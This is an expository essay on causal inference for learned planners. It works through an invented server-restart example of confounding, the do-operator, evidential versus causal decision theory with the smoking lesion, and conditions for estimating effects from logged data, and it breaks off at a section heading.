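# Whether learned planners' estimates of action outcomes support causal decision-making

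## Background: predicting outcomes and causing them

A planner compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. Many planners get their predictions from records of earlier behaviour, such as driving demonstrations, hospital treatment histories or the logs of a data centre's operators. These records show which outcomes accompanied which actions. To choose well, a planner usually needs to predict what each action would cause, which can differ from what accompanied that action in the past. Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that people who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who do not, but staying away from the doctor does not make people healthier. Causal inference is the field that studies such differences. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as the science of the consequences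 of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions beyond those sufficient for describing associations.

### A planner that learns from operators' logs

Suppose a company wants software to handle server faults. When a server misbehaves, the software can restart it or wait to see whether it recovers by itself. The company has years of logs from human operators who faced the same choice. These logs are observational data, meaning records of actions and outcomes in which the learner did not choose the actions. The operators chose them by some mixture of written procedure and habit, and the rule they followed is called the behaviour policy, even if no one wrote it down.

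An engineer uses the logs to train a world model, which predicts what follows from a situation and an action. The planner feeds the world model the current fault with each candidate action and scores the predictions. The score is usually expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its predicted probability. An outcome's value is a number for how good it is. If recovery counts as 1 and anything else as 0, an action's expected utility is its predicted recovery rate.

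The same parts appear in current robotics work. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) train video generators on clips, each consisting of a scene X, an action A and the video Y that followed. A planner then favours the action whose generated video scores best. The generator learns P(Y | X, A), the distribution of videos among clips with that scene and that action, but the planner needs the distribution of videos that would result from setting the action. Kim and colleagues assume in one sentence that "standard identifiability conditions" hold, which makes the two distributions equal. The assumption is legitimate and openly stated, but it is the only basis for reading the generator's predictions causally, and a generator's accuracy on held-out clips from the same source is no evidence for it. Yu (2026) writes in *On the Capability Separation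 Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that a predictor fitted to observed histories, actions and outcomes "is not automatically an interventional world model".

A cruder failure is possible too. If the behaviour policy nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a world model can fit the records without making any use of the action it receives. *AnyGoal* (2026) gives the formula for what such a model ends up predicting:

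$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, T is the true dynamics and π is the behaviour policy. The result is a forecast of what usually happens next, and it is the same whichever action the planner proposes. One safeguard against this is support (also called positivity), the condition that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action under consideration in each relevant kind of case. The estimates in the example below are misleading even though there is ample support and they vary with the action.

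### The repair example

The case is an invented one. Half of all server faults are severe and half are mild. Operators restart the server in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and otherwise they wait. In severe cases the server recovers with probability 0.5 after a restart and 0.3 without one; in mild cases the figures are 0.9 and 0.8. So a restart helps whatever the severity. A thousand faults would leave a record like this, on average:

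| Fault | Operators' action | Cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Restart | 400 | 200 |
| Severe | Wait | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | Restart | 100 | 90 |
| Mild | Wait | 400 | 320 |

Now suppose that the log lists only the action and the outcome, because operators judged severity by eye and never typed it in. A world model trained on this log learns the conditional estimate, P(outcome | action), which is the frequency of an outcome among the cases where operators took the action. Operators restarted 500 servers and 290 of those recovered. They waited on the other 500 and 350 recovered. Hence

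- P(recovery | restart) = 290/500 = 0.58
- P(recovery | wait) = 350/500 = 0.70

and a planner that maximises the predicted recovery rate will wait every time.

Both figures are correct as descriptions of the log. What spoils them as a guide to action is that the operators sent the hard cases to restart: 400 of the 500 restarted servers had severe faults, against 100 of the 500 that operators left alone. Severity influenced the operators' choice and it also influenced recovery. A common cause of the action and the outcome is a confounder. (Statisticians know the reversal itself, where an action looks better in every subgroup and worse in the total, as Simpson's paradox.)

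The pattern is not unusual, since people who are good at their jobs tend to save drastic measures for bad cases. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will correlate with poor health afterwards because the doctor gives them to sicker patients.

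### Setting an action instead of observing it

To say exactly what "if the planner took it" means, one needs a description of how the data came about. The standard description is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each variable, giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things together: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model does determine; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function makes an assignment

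$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

in which pa, short for parents, stands for the direct causes. The direction of the arrow matters. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, gives the case of pushing a book across a desk: a different force would put the book somewhere else, whereas moving the book does nothing to a force that nobody has applied yet. Probabilities alone do not record this, because Bayes' rule turns P(position | force) into P(force | position) and back without complaint.

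For the repair example three equations are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{severity} &\leftarrow f_S(u_S)\\
\text{action} &\leftarrow f_A(\text{severity}, u_A)\\
\text{recovery} &\leftarrow f_R(\text{severity}, \text{action}, u_R)
\end{aligned}$$

The middle equation is the behaviour policy, where u_A stands for everything besides severity that influences the operator's choice. Applying do(restart) replaces this equation with "action ← restart" and leaves the other two unchanged. The frequency of recovery in the altered model is the interventional estimate, P(recovery | do(restart)), which is how often servers would recover if something outside the usual causes set the action to restart. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with an espresso machine. A working gauge that reads zero is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking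 the gauge and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

With the operators' equation gone, severity has no say in which servers get a restart. Each action meets the faults as they come, half severe and half mild:

- P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- P(recovery | do(wait)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

| Action | Conditional estimate | Interventional estimate |
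|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Wait | 0.70 | 0.55 |

(0.70 appears twice by coincidence.) Waiting is ahead by 12 points in the conditional estimates, but restarting is actually ahead by 15.

Cho derives the general relation between the two columns. With r for recovery, a for the action and s for severity, it reads

$$P(r \mid a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}\,P(r \mid a, s), \qquad P(r \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(r \mid a, s)$$

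The only difference is the fraction, which is how often operators took the action at that severity divided by how often they took it overall. For restarting, it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in severe cases and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in mild ones; for waiting, the two values swap. So when the planner compares its conditional estimates, it is comparing restarting on a set of servers where 80% of faults are severe with waiting on a set where 20% are.

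A planner that always waits predicts a recovery rate of 0.70 but achieves only 0.55. The operators whose logs it learned from did better, recovering 640 of their 1,000 servers, a rate of 0.64. A policy of always restarting would have outperformed both, with a rate of 0.70.

Confounding can also make an action look more effective than it is. Schulte and Poupart describe a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and who scores only if, in addition, the goalkeeper is unwell. The player and the goalkeeper each have an independent 50% chance of being healthy. A coach who cannot see the player's health but sees the player shoot from close range should put the chance of a goal at one half, because the player shoots only when healthy. If the coach orders a shot from close range, the chance is one quarter, because the order gives no information about the player's health.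 For a player who is close to the goal and knows they are healthy, both probabilities are one half. Whether the conditional and interventional estimates agree therefore depends partly on who is learning and what they can see.

The do-operator relies on the assumption that replacing one equation leaves the rest intact, which Wang and colleagues list as autonomy. This assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose the operators always moved traffic off a server before restarting it, but the software does not. The recovery equation behind the logs then does not describe restarts by the software, so the 0.70 for restarting no longer applies to them.

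### Three levels of question, and a second notation

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-operator, sorted questions about a system into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining.

- Association: how often do servers recover when operators have restarted them?
- Intervention: how often would servers recover if the software restarted them?
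- Counterfactual: this server, on which the operators waited, stayed down; would it have recovered if they had restarted it?

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels of the hierarchy by time. Interventional questions typically concern outcomes that are still open, while counterfactual questions concern a case that has already been settled. The answers can differ greatly for the same action. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, you call heads, and you lose. The interventional effect of calling heads instead of tails is zero, because either call wins half the time. Given that you called heads and lost, the counterfactual difference is $10,000. Computing a counterfactual answer requires more of the structural model than computing an interventional estimate, because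 the noise in that particular case must be inferred.

Much of the statistical literature expresses the same ideas without an equation for every variable. Y(a) denotes the potential outcome of a case under action a. Every fault in the repair example then has two potential outcomes, Y(restart) and Y(wait), fixed by the nature of the fault. A log can record only one of them for each fault. The recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the action the operators took, which Wang and colleagues write as Y = Y(A) and call consistency. The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974.

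In this notation, the interventional estimate for restarting is the average of Y(restart) over all faults, and the conditional estimate is the average of Y(restart) over only the faults where operators chose to restart. The counterfactual about the server that stayed down concerns Y(restart) among cases with A = wait and Y = no recovery. In a structural model, Y(a) is the value the recovery equation gives for a case, with that case's own noise, after do(a) replaces the action's equation. Many papers call any potential outcome a "counterfactual", even when the question is only interventional.

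### Why a longer log does not help

Increasing the log from a thousand entries to ten million would make the estimates settle more tightly on 0.58 and 0.70. It would not move them toward the interventional figures, because the estimates accurately measure patterns in the logged data rather than the effects of intervening.

In a second invented data centre, operators toss a coin to decide whether to restart a server, and severity affects neither the decision nor recovery. Servers recover 58% of the time after a restart and 70% of the time without one. The log has the same frequencies of actions and outcomes as the first data centre's log, but here the conditional estimates are also the interventional ones, and waiting really is better. Nobody can tell from the log alone which data centre it came from. An effect is identifiable if the available data and stated causal assumptions determine it.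 The effect of restarting is not identifiable from the log alone, and Kaddour and colleagues write that no amount of data will isolate an effect in that situation.

Yu proves a version of this for learned controllers. The proof gives the learner the exact probability distribution behind the demonstrations, so the problem cannot come from too little data or poor training. Two environments can still produce the same distribution while an action has different effects in each, if the records omit something that affected both the demonstrator's choices and the outcomes. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which every learner restricted to observational data has positive worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost compared with the best available policy. The same is true of the pair of data centres. Waiting loses 0.15 in the first, restarting loses 0.12 in the second, and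 the best random mixture of the two actions still loses about 0.07 in either one.

The problem extends beyond badly chosen examples. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined. They remark that more computation does not help, just as more data of the same kind does not. But the theorem applies only to a learner that has nothing except lower-level data. Knowing how the operators decided, and having a record of what they saw, can be enough to recover effects from logs. Randomized data can also be enough. In the repair example, a few hundred faults in which a coin flip chose the action would probably show that restarting works better.

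## Choosing the quantity the decision needs

The repair planner failed because it calculated expected utility from the conditional estimates, when the interventional ones would have led it to restart the server. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which kind of estimate an agent should use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should pick the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act, while under causal decision theory (CDT), it should pick the act that it expects to cause the best outcome. An evidentialist can also consistently restart the server, so the repair example doesn't refute EDT.

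### The two formulas

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both theories in the same notation. Let a be an act, e an outcome and u(e) the outcome's value. Let s be a hidden state, meaning a fact that the agent cannot observe and that may influence both the act and the outcome. Under EDT the agent maximises

$$\sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

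and under CDT it maximises

$$\sum_e P(e \mid do(a))\,u(e), \qquad P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

The two theories differ only in how they weight the hidden state s. An evidentialist uses the probability of s given the act, while a causal theorist uses the probability of s without regard to the act. Both condition on anything the agent has already observed. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two quantities as E[U | D = d, Obs] and E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where D is the decision, U the utility and Obs the agent's observations. In this literature, P usually stands for the agent's degrees of belief, which need not match logged frequencies.

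### Earlier versions of the causal formula

Causal theorists did not start from the do-operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that an agent should replace conditional probabilities with probabilities of conditionals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(A > S_i)\,U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

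Here A > S means that if the agent were to do A, S would hold. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference as one between two ways of supposing something. If an engineer learns that operators restarted a server, she should infer that the fault was probably severe. If she instead asks what would have happened had they restarted a server they left alone, she keeps the severity as it was and changes only the action.

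Gibbard and Harper's formula runs into trouble with chance. If nobody flips a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals don't add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided such conditionals. He separated the factors the agent's act may influence, C, from those it may not, K:

$$\sum_{K} P(K) \sum_{C} P(C \mid A, K)\,U(A, C, K)$$

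In the server example, K is the severity of the fault and C is whether the server recovers. With recovery worth 1, the formula reproduces the interventional estimates. Everitt and colleagues present their do-operator formula as Skyrms's version in Pearl's notation.

Lewis's version (1981) is shorter:

$$\sum_{K} P(K)\,U(A, K)$$

Each K is now a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how, if at all, the agent's present acts would affect each thing it cares about. A small example is "This server will recover if restarted and stay down otherwise." It specifies both potential outcomes, Y(restart) and Y(wait). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the versions make the same recommendations when their background assumptions hold.

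All of them depend on a good choice of K. Suppose a planner takes "the server will recover" and "the server will not recover" as its two states and gives each a fixed probability. Restarting and waiting then get the same score, so the planner will wait if restarting has any downside. Lewis pointed out this defect in the general formula and allowed only dependency hypotheses as states. An engineer can make the opposite mistake by leaving severity out of the model and treating recovery as pure chance given the action. With no hidden state left, P(e | do(a)) equals P(e | a), and the causal formula gives the same misleading figures as before, 0.58 and 0.70. Writing "do" in a planner's objective therefore does not prevent these mistakes by itself. Everitt and colleagues show that moving uncertainty out of the hidden state, as this engineer does, never changes what an evidentialist agent does but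 can change what a causal agent does, and they describe where to put the uncertainty as an open question.

### The smoking lesion

The standard test case for the two theories is the smoking lesion problem. When the public learned in the 1950s that smokers got far more cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The problem supposes that they were right, so that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.

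(Since smoking does cause cancer, the premise confuses people. The web entry *Smoking Lesion* recommends an equivalent puzzle about toxoplasmosis, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten.)

Everitt and colleagues give figures for the parasite that also work for the lesion. Half of all people have the lesion. For simplicity, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smokers make up 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of those without it. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, so smoking with cancer is worth −9. By Bayes' rule, the probability of having the lesion is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking.

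| Act | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Abstain | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

On these figures, an evidentialist abstains and a causal theorist smokes. The evidential score is 1 − 10 × P(lesion | smoke) for smoking and −10 × P(lesion | abstain) for abstaining. So the evidentialist abstains only if the lesion is more than 10 percentage points more likely given smoking than given abstaining. In the table, the difference is 60 points.

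The proportions are the ones from the repair example, with the lesion in the place of severity.

### The case for causal probabilities

Causal theorists say that a correlation gives no reason to act if the act does not produce it. Smoking leaves the smoker with −9 instead of −10 if she has the lesion, and with 1 instead of 0 if she doesn't, so she is better off by 1 either way. Abstaining would only deprive her of some evidence about a lesion that she already has or lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an efficacious act, which helps to bring about a good outcome, from an auspicious one, which is a sign of it.

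*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies an argument about an informed friend to a different puzzle, but the argument also strengthens the case for smoking here. Suppose a friend has seen the smoker's genetic test and wants the best for her. The friend would tell her to smoke whether or not the test found the lesion. She knows this in advance, so she can take the advice without hearing it. An evidentialist who abstains is rejecting advice that she knows any well-informed friend would give.

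Another objection in the same chapter is that the evidential calculation gives the same result whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates a disposition to it, because the conditional probabilities are the same. A planner's designer would usually want the result to depend on which is true.

### The case for evidential probabilities, and the tickle defence

Evidentialists have reasons for keeping causation out of the rule for choice. Conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still argue about what causal influence is. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT, left out causal relations to keep his theory simple. His formula also gives an act the same score however one divides up the states, so it avoids the problem of choosing K. And a causal theorist has to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act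 even though it would be happier to learn that it was going to choose another.

Abstaining still seems unreasonable, so many evidentialists deny that EDT recommends it. They argue that an agent should condition on all its evidence, and that the calculation above leaves out what the smoker knows about herself. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the idea that the lesion produces a noticeable sensation, such as a craving. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, Jeffrey gave a version of it, and Arif Ahmed discusses it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

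The defence goes through five steps:

1. The lesion influences a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are. Call this knowledge T.
3. Once she takes T into account, her choice gives no further evidence of the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke, T) = P(lesion | abstain, T).
4. EDT tells her to use all her evidence, so these are the probabilities that belong in the formula.
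5. The weights on the lesion are now the same for both acts. Smoking is better by 1 with the lesion and by 1 without it, so she smokes.

The correlation can vanish, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a population of 8,000, 90% of people with the lesion crave tobacco, as do 10% of people without it. Suppose also that 7 in 8 people with the craving smoke and 1 in 8 people without it smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. The overall smoking rates are still 80% with the lesion and 20% without it.

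| Group | People | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 3,500 | 3,150 | 90% |
| Craving, abstains | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| No craving, smokes | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| No craving, abstains | 3,500 | 350 | 10% |

Someone who notices the craving should put the probability of the lesion at 0.9. She knows this before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her evidential scores are −8 for smoking and −9 for abstaining, or 0 and −1 if she has no craving. Smoking scores higher in both cases, so EDT now recommends it, as CDT does.

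### When the agent cannot see what moves it

The defence requires that the agent choose on the basis of her beliefs and desires, know what they are, and believe that the lesion works through them. Eells's original argument also assumed a conjunctive fork, in which two effects of a common cause are independent of each other once the cause is fixed. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (published online in 2022), later defended EDT without that assumption.

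The most common objection is that people often lack this self-knowledge. Lewis and John Pollock argued that some agents do not choose by their beliefs and desires, or do not know them, and that a theory of rational choice should give these agents good advice too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, she may still learn something about herself from what she picks.

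Suppose, in the example above, that the lesion also pushes people towards smoking in a way they cannot feel, so that among those with the craving, 90% of people with the lesion smoke but only 60% of the others do. The probability of having the lesion is then about 0.93 for a craver who smokes and 0.69 for one who abstains. This gap of 24 points is well over the 10-point threshold, so the evidentialist abstains again. With a gap below 10 points, the evidentialist would still smoke, so the agent's self-knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but the defence doesn't guarantee that it will be good enough.

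Skyrms raised a different problem, about how an agent reaches the self-knowledge that the defence assumes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it for Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, but it works the same way for the lesion. Suppose an evidentialist becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential score, and her choice stops being evidence of the lesion only as she becomes certain what she will do. While she is undecided, the gap is large, so she leans towards abstaining. As she becomes nearly certain that she will abstain, the gap shrinks below 10 points and smoking starts to look better, so she leans back towards smoking. She can get stuck just short of deciding to abstain.

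Huttegger's repair lets the correlation fade as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is getting closer to certainty. In the models he studies, deliberation about Newcomb's problem then settles on the act that causal theorists recommend. He describes the result as modest, and says that the two theories still conflict where a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Even if the repair succeeded completely, Howard Sobel's objection would still apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that EDT does not reach the right recommendation for the right reasons. His objection seems fair, since the smoker in the table smokes because of a fact about her introspection, and it is odd that she should need such a reason when smoking is harmless.

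Step 3 is often easier to satisfy with a software planner than with a person. If the planner computes its action from recorded inputs, plus perhaps a random number, then anyone who knows those inputs learns nothing more about the severity of the fault from seeing the action. Step 3 therefore holds, provided the planner conditions on all the inputs that influenced its choice.

### Other agents' data and the agent's own choice

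People in this debate often merge the claim that raw frequencies from other agents' behaviour can mislead a decision-maker with the claim that rational choice requires causal probabilities. Evidentialists can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the first matters more to anyone building a planner from logs.

The 0.58 in the repair log is the recovery rate among servers that operators restarted. An evidentialist planner should instead use the probability that this server recovers given that the planner itself restarts it. The operators' restarts and the planner's have different causes. Operators could see how severe a fault was, but the planner cannot observe this, so its decision to restart is no evidence of severity.

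MacDermott and colleagues observe that a model for EDT is easier to get than one for CDT. They write that one can estimate P(U | D, Obs) for EDT by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording what they observed, what they did and how it turned out. For CDT, one would in principle run a randomised trial on similar agents, assigning their actions from outside the system. The EDT method works only if the agents are similar in how they reach their decisions and in what they see when they do. The operators don't meet this condition because they saw the severity, which the planner doesn't see.

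When no sufficiently similar agents exist, an evidentialist can use a causal model to predict its own case. It first uses the data D, with whatever causal assumptions it finds credible, to judge how the world works. It then models its own situation, including what influences its own choice, and conditions on its act in that second model. If r is recovery, G a hypothesis about the causal structure, and the act is no evidence about which G is true, the calculation is

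$$P(r \mid \text{I do } a, D) = \sum_G P(G \mid D) \sum_s P(s \mid \text{I do } a, G, D)\,P(r \mid s, a, G)$$

Suppose the planner's engineers know the first data centre's structure and its figures for severity. Severity doesn't influence the planner's choice, so the middle factor is 0.5 for each kind of fault, and the planner gets 0.70 for restarting and 0.55 for waiting. These are the interventional estimates, and an evidentialist can reach them without a do-operator in the decision rule.

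The formula does not supply causal knowledge that the planner lacks. In the example of two data centres with identical logs, restarting is better in the first and waiting is better in the second. The logs cannot show which one the planner is in, so P(G | D) stays at the planner's prior. With even odds, restarting scores 0.64 and waiting 0.625, but waiting scores higher if the probability of the first data centre is below about 0.44. A causal decision theorist with the same uncertainty would do the same calculation, so switching decision theories does not solve the identification problem.

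Evidentialism and CDT differ even if "I restart" obeys every rule that do(restart) obeys, though a causal theorist may object that only the notation has changed. The evidentialist treats the independence of its choice and the hidden state as a belief about its own case, which could be false. A causal theorist ignores what the act indicates about the hidden state, even when the two are correlated. Both can use causal knowledge about how servers fail, and they disagree only about what to do when the agent's own choice is evidence of something it does not influence.

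### When the choice makes a difference

In practice, the choice between evidential and causal decision theory matters when, given everything the planner observes (Obs), learning its action a would change the probability of some fact s that affects the outcome but that the action does not influence. If P(s | a, Obs) = P(s | Obs) for every such fact, the evidential and causal quantities are equal. This is true when a coin flip sets the action, when the planner observes every common cause of its action and the outcome, and when the action depends only on inputs the planner conditions on.

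There are four cases to watch for:

- **The people in the log knew something the planner does not.** The log's conditional estimates then differ from the interventional ones, as in the repair example. Both theories call for the corrected figures, so the work to be done is estimation.
- **Something outside the planner's observations influences its choice and the outcome.** Suppose operators switch the planner to an aggressive mode on servers they think are badly damaged, but the world model never receives the mode as an input. A restart is now evidence of severe damage. Adding the mode to the inputs removes the difference, just as noticing the craving does for the smoker. If nobody can find or record the influence, the theories may really disagree.
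- **The planner treats its whole plan as evidence.** Everitt and colleagues give the example of a person who may have the toxoplasmosis parasite and can see a doctor, at a cost of 4, for a certain cure. If she takes only her next act as evidence, skipping the doctor scores about −4.3, so she goes. If she also counts her intention never to pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy, skipping the doctor rises to about −3.5, and she stays at home. CDT has no such split, because future interventions are no evidence about the present.
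- **Something in the environment has predicted the planner's choice, or runs a copy of it.** Newcomb's problem is the model case. The two theories agree again if the planner can observe the prediction before it acts. If it can't, better data about the world will not settle the matter, and whoever designs the planner has to decide which probability it should use.

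## Estimating effects when the reasons for past actions were recorded

Suppose the operators had recorded the severity of each fault before acting on it. The log would then contain the full table from the repair example, and an engineer could use any of several methods to get the interventional estimates from it, 0.70 for restarting and 0.55 for waiting. The same methods work on hospital records or driving logs, where the reasons behind an action may fill hundreds of columns. These methods all depend on three conditions.

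### Three conditions

Let s stand for whatever the learner conditions on, which here is the severity. In the terms used so far, the conditions that Ge, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, set out are these:

- Consistency: whenever the log shows action a, the recorded outcome is the potential outcome Y(a). This fails if operators wrote "restart" for both a soft reboot and a power cycle and the two work differently. Ge and colleagues add that one case's action must not affect another case's outcome, which fails if restarting one server pushes its traffic onto its neighbours.
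- No unrecorded common cause: among cases with the same s, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. Severe faults that the operators restarted must be no more and no less likely to recover under a restart than severe faults they left alone.
- Support: P(a | s) is above zero for each action in each kind of case. Ge and colleagues also keep it above a fixed positive number, which excludes actions that are possible but vanishingly rare.

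Three lines of algebra then lead from the quantity the planner needs to quantities in the log:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(Y(a)=y) &= \sum_s P(s)\,P(Y(a)=y \mid s)\\
&= \sum_s P(s)\,P(Y(a)=y \mid s, a)\\
&= \sum_s P(s)\,P(Y=y \mid s, a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line groups the cases by s. The second restricts each group to the cases that received action a. Support guarantees that every group has such cases, and the restriction doesn't change the result if there is no unrecorded common cause. The third line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, by consistency.

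An engineer can check support by counting, and can learn a good deal about consistency by asking the operators what they did. The second condition is harder to check because it can be violated without any sign in the data, as the two data centres with identical logs showed.

A log can have the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, and still give wrong estimates of which actions are best. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) construct an environment with two states and two actions where the property holds both in the passive records and under intervention. In each state, the policy that looks best in the records takes the opposite action to the policy that is actually best.

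### Why it is enough to record the action's causes

The second condition is about potential outcomes, which nobody can observe in full. It is easier to judge when the learner conditions on every direct cause of the action. Schulte and Poupart prove that the conditional and interventional estimates are equal in that case.

In a causal model, the probability of a complete case is a product with one factor for each variable, giving its probability given its direct causes. Applying do(a) deletes the action's factor and leaves the others alone. Let x be what the learner conditions on, y the outcome and u everything else. For any case in which the action is a,

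$$P(u,y,x,a) = P_{do(a)}(u,y,x)\;P(a \mid \mathrm{pa}_A)$$

where pa stands for the direct causes of the action, as before. Now condition on x and a:

$$P(y \mid x,a) = \frac{\sum_u P_{do(a)}(u,y,x)\,P(a \mid \mathrm{pa}_A)}{\sum_{u,y'} P_{do(a)}(u,y',x)\,P(a \mid \mathrm{pa}_A)} = P(y \mid x, do(a))$$

Because x includes all the direct causes, the factor P(a | pa) is the same in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The factor must not be zero, so support is needed here too. In the repair example, the factor for a restart is 0.8 in all severe cases. If the log omits severity, the factor is 0.8 in some terms of the sum and 0.2 in others, so it doesn't cancel.

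The behaviour policy may include unlogged randomness, such as a coin toss, as long as it affects only the action. The learner can also ignore much of what it observes. In Schulte and Poupart's driving example, the decision to brake depends on the car in front and its tail light, so the learner needs those two and can ignore the rest of the scene.

Adding more variables can be harmful. If x contains an effect of the action, the equation remains true, but it gives a forecast for someone who has already seen that effect, and a planner has to choose before seeing it. This mistake is easy to make when records don't show timing precisely. A car's own brake light can have the same timestamp as the braking that switched it on. A severity rating is safe to condition on if the operator entered it before the restart, but a rating entered ten minutes later may partly describe what the restart did.

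### Learning from one's own actions and from other people's

Which learners have access to all the causes of the actions in their data? Schulte and Poupart answer this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. They call two policies observation-equivalent if they choose on the basis of the same observations. An agent that explores for itself gathers data with one policy in order to learn a better one, and both have the same inputs. Everything that influenced the exploratory actions is therefore available to the learner, and the proof above applies. The argument covers four settings:

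| Setting | Where the causes of the actions are | Are the two estimates equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Online: the agent learns from its own exploration | In the agent's own inputs | Yes |
| On-policy: the policy under evaluation also produced the data | In that policy's inputs | Yes |
| Fully observed: demonstrator and learner both see the whole state | In the shared state | Yes |
| Offline, with a demonstrator who sees more than the learner | Partly outside the data | Not in general |

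The online row includes agents that reuse old experience or sometimes act at random. An agent that follows its current policy 90% of the time and otherwise picks a random action gathers data with a different policy from the one it is learning, but its choices still depend only on its inputs and the random numbers.

For the last row, Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which a driving system learns from drone footage. The human drivers braked partly because they saw the tail lights of the car ahead, which the drone did not record. Their hockey coach is in the same position, and the coach's error carries over into longer plans. Suppose the coach considers having a player who is close to the goal shoot half the time. A shot ends the attack, and if the player holds back, the team keeps the puck near the goal half the time and faces the same choice again. With the conditional chance of scoring,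 1/2, the policy's value V satisfies

$$V = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,V, \qquad\text{so } V = \tfrac13$$

If we use the interventional chance of 1/4, the first term is 1/8 and V is 1/6. The coach expects twice as many goals as the policy would produce.

The argument depends on Schulte and Poupart's explicit assumption that the agent is "transparent to itself", meaning it is aware of what causes its own actions. People may not be, but Schulte and Poupart think the assumption is reasonable for software because a program's interface defines its possible inputs. That seems right about what the agent could know, but the training data may not contain all of it, and an online learner can lose the guarantee in at least two ways.

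Some causes of an agent's actions can be missing even when a model learns from the agent's own experience. This can happen when the model receives too little of the agent's history. Schulte and Poupart's theorem conditions on the agent's current observation and its beliefs about what it cannot see, which summarise its past observations. If the exploring policy used the last twenty frames of video and the world model receives only the current frame, the other nineteen act as unrecorded causes of the action. Causes can also be lost when an engineer drops a sensor from the stored data because it seems redundant. If the policy used that sensor to choose actions, the data omits a reason for those actions, as data from another agent might.

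Similar caution applies in the fully observed setting. Schulte and Poupart's example is the first phase of AlphaGo's training, which used Go games played by human masters. Nothing on a Go board is hidden, so predictions of the next position are safe from confounding. Predictions of who wins are less safe, because the player's strength isn't visible on the board and affects both the current move and how well they play the rest of the game.

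### Back-door adjustment

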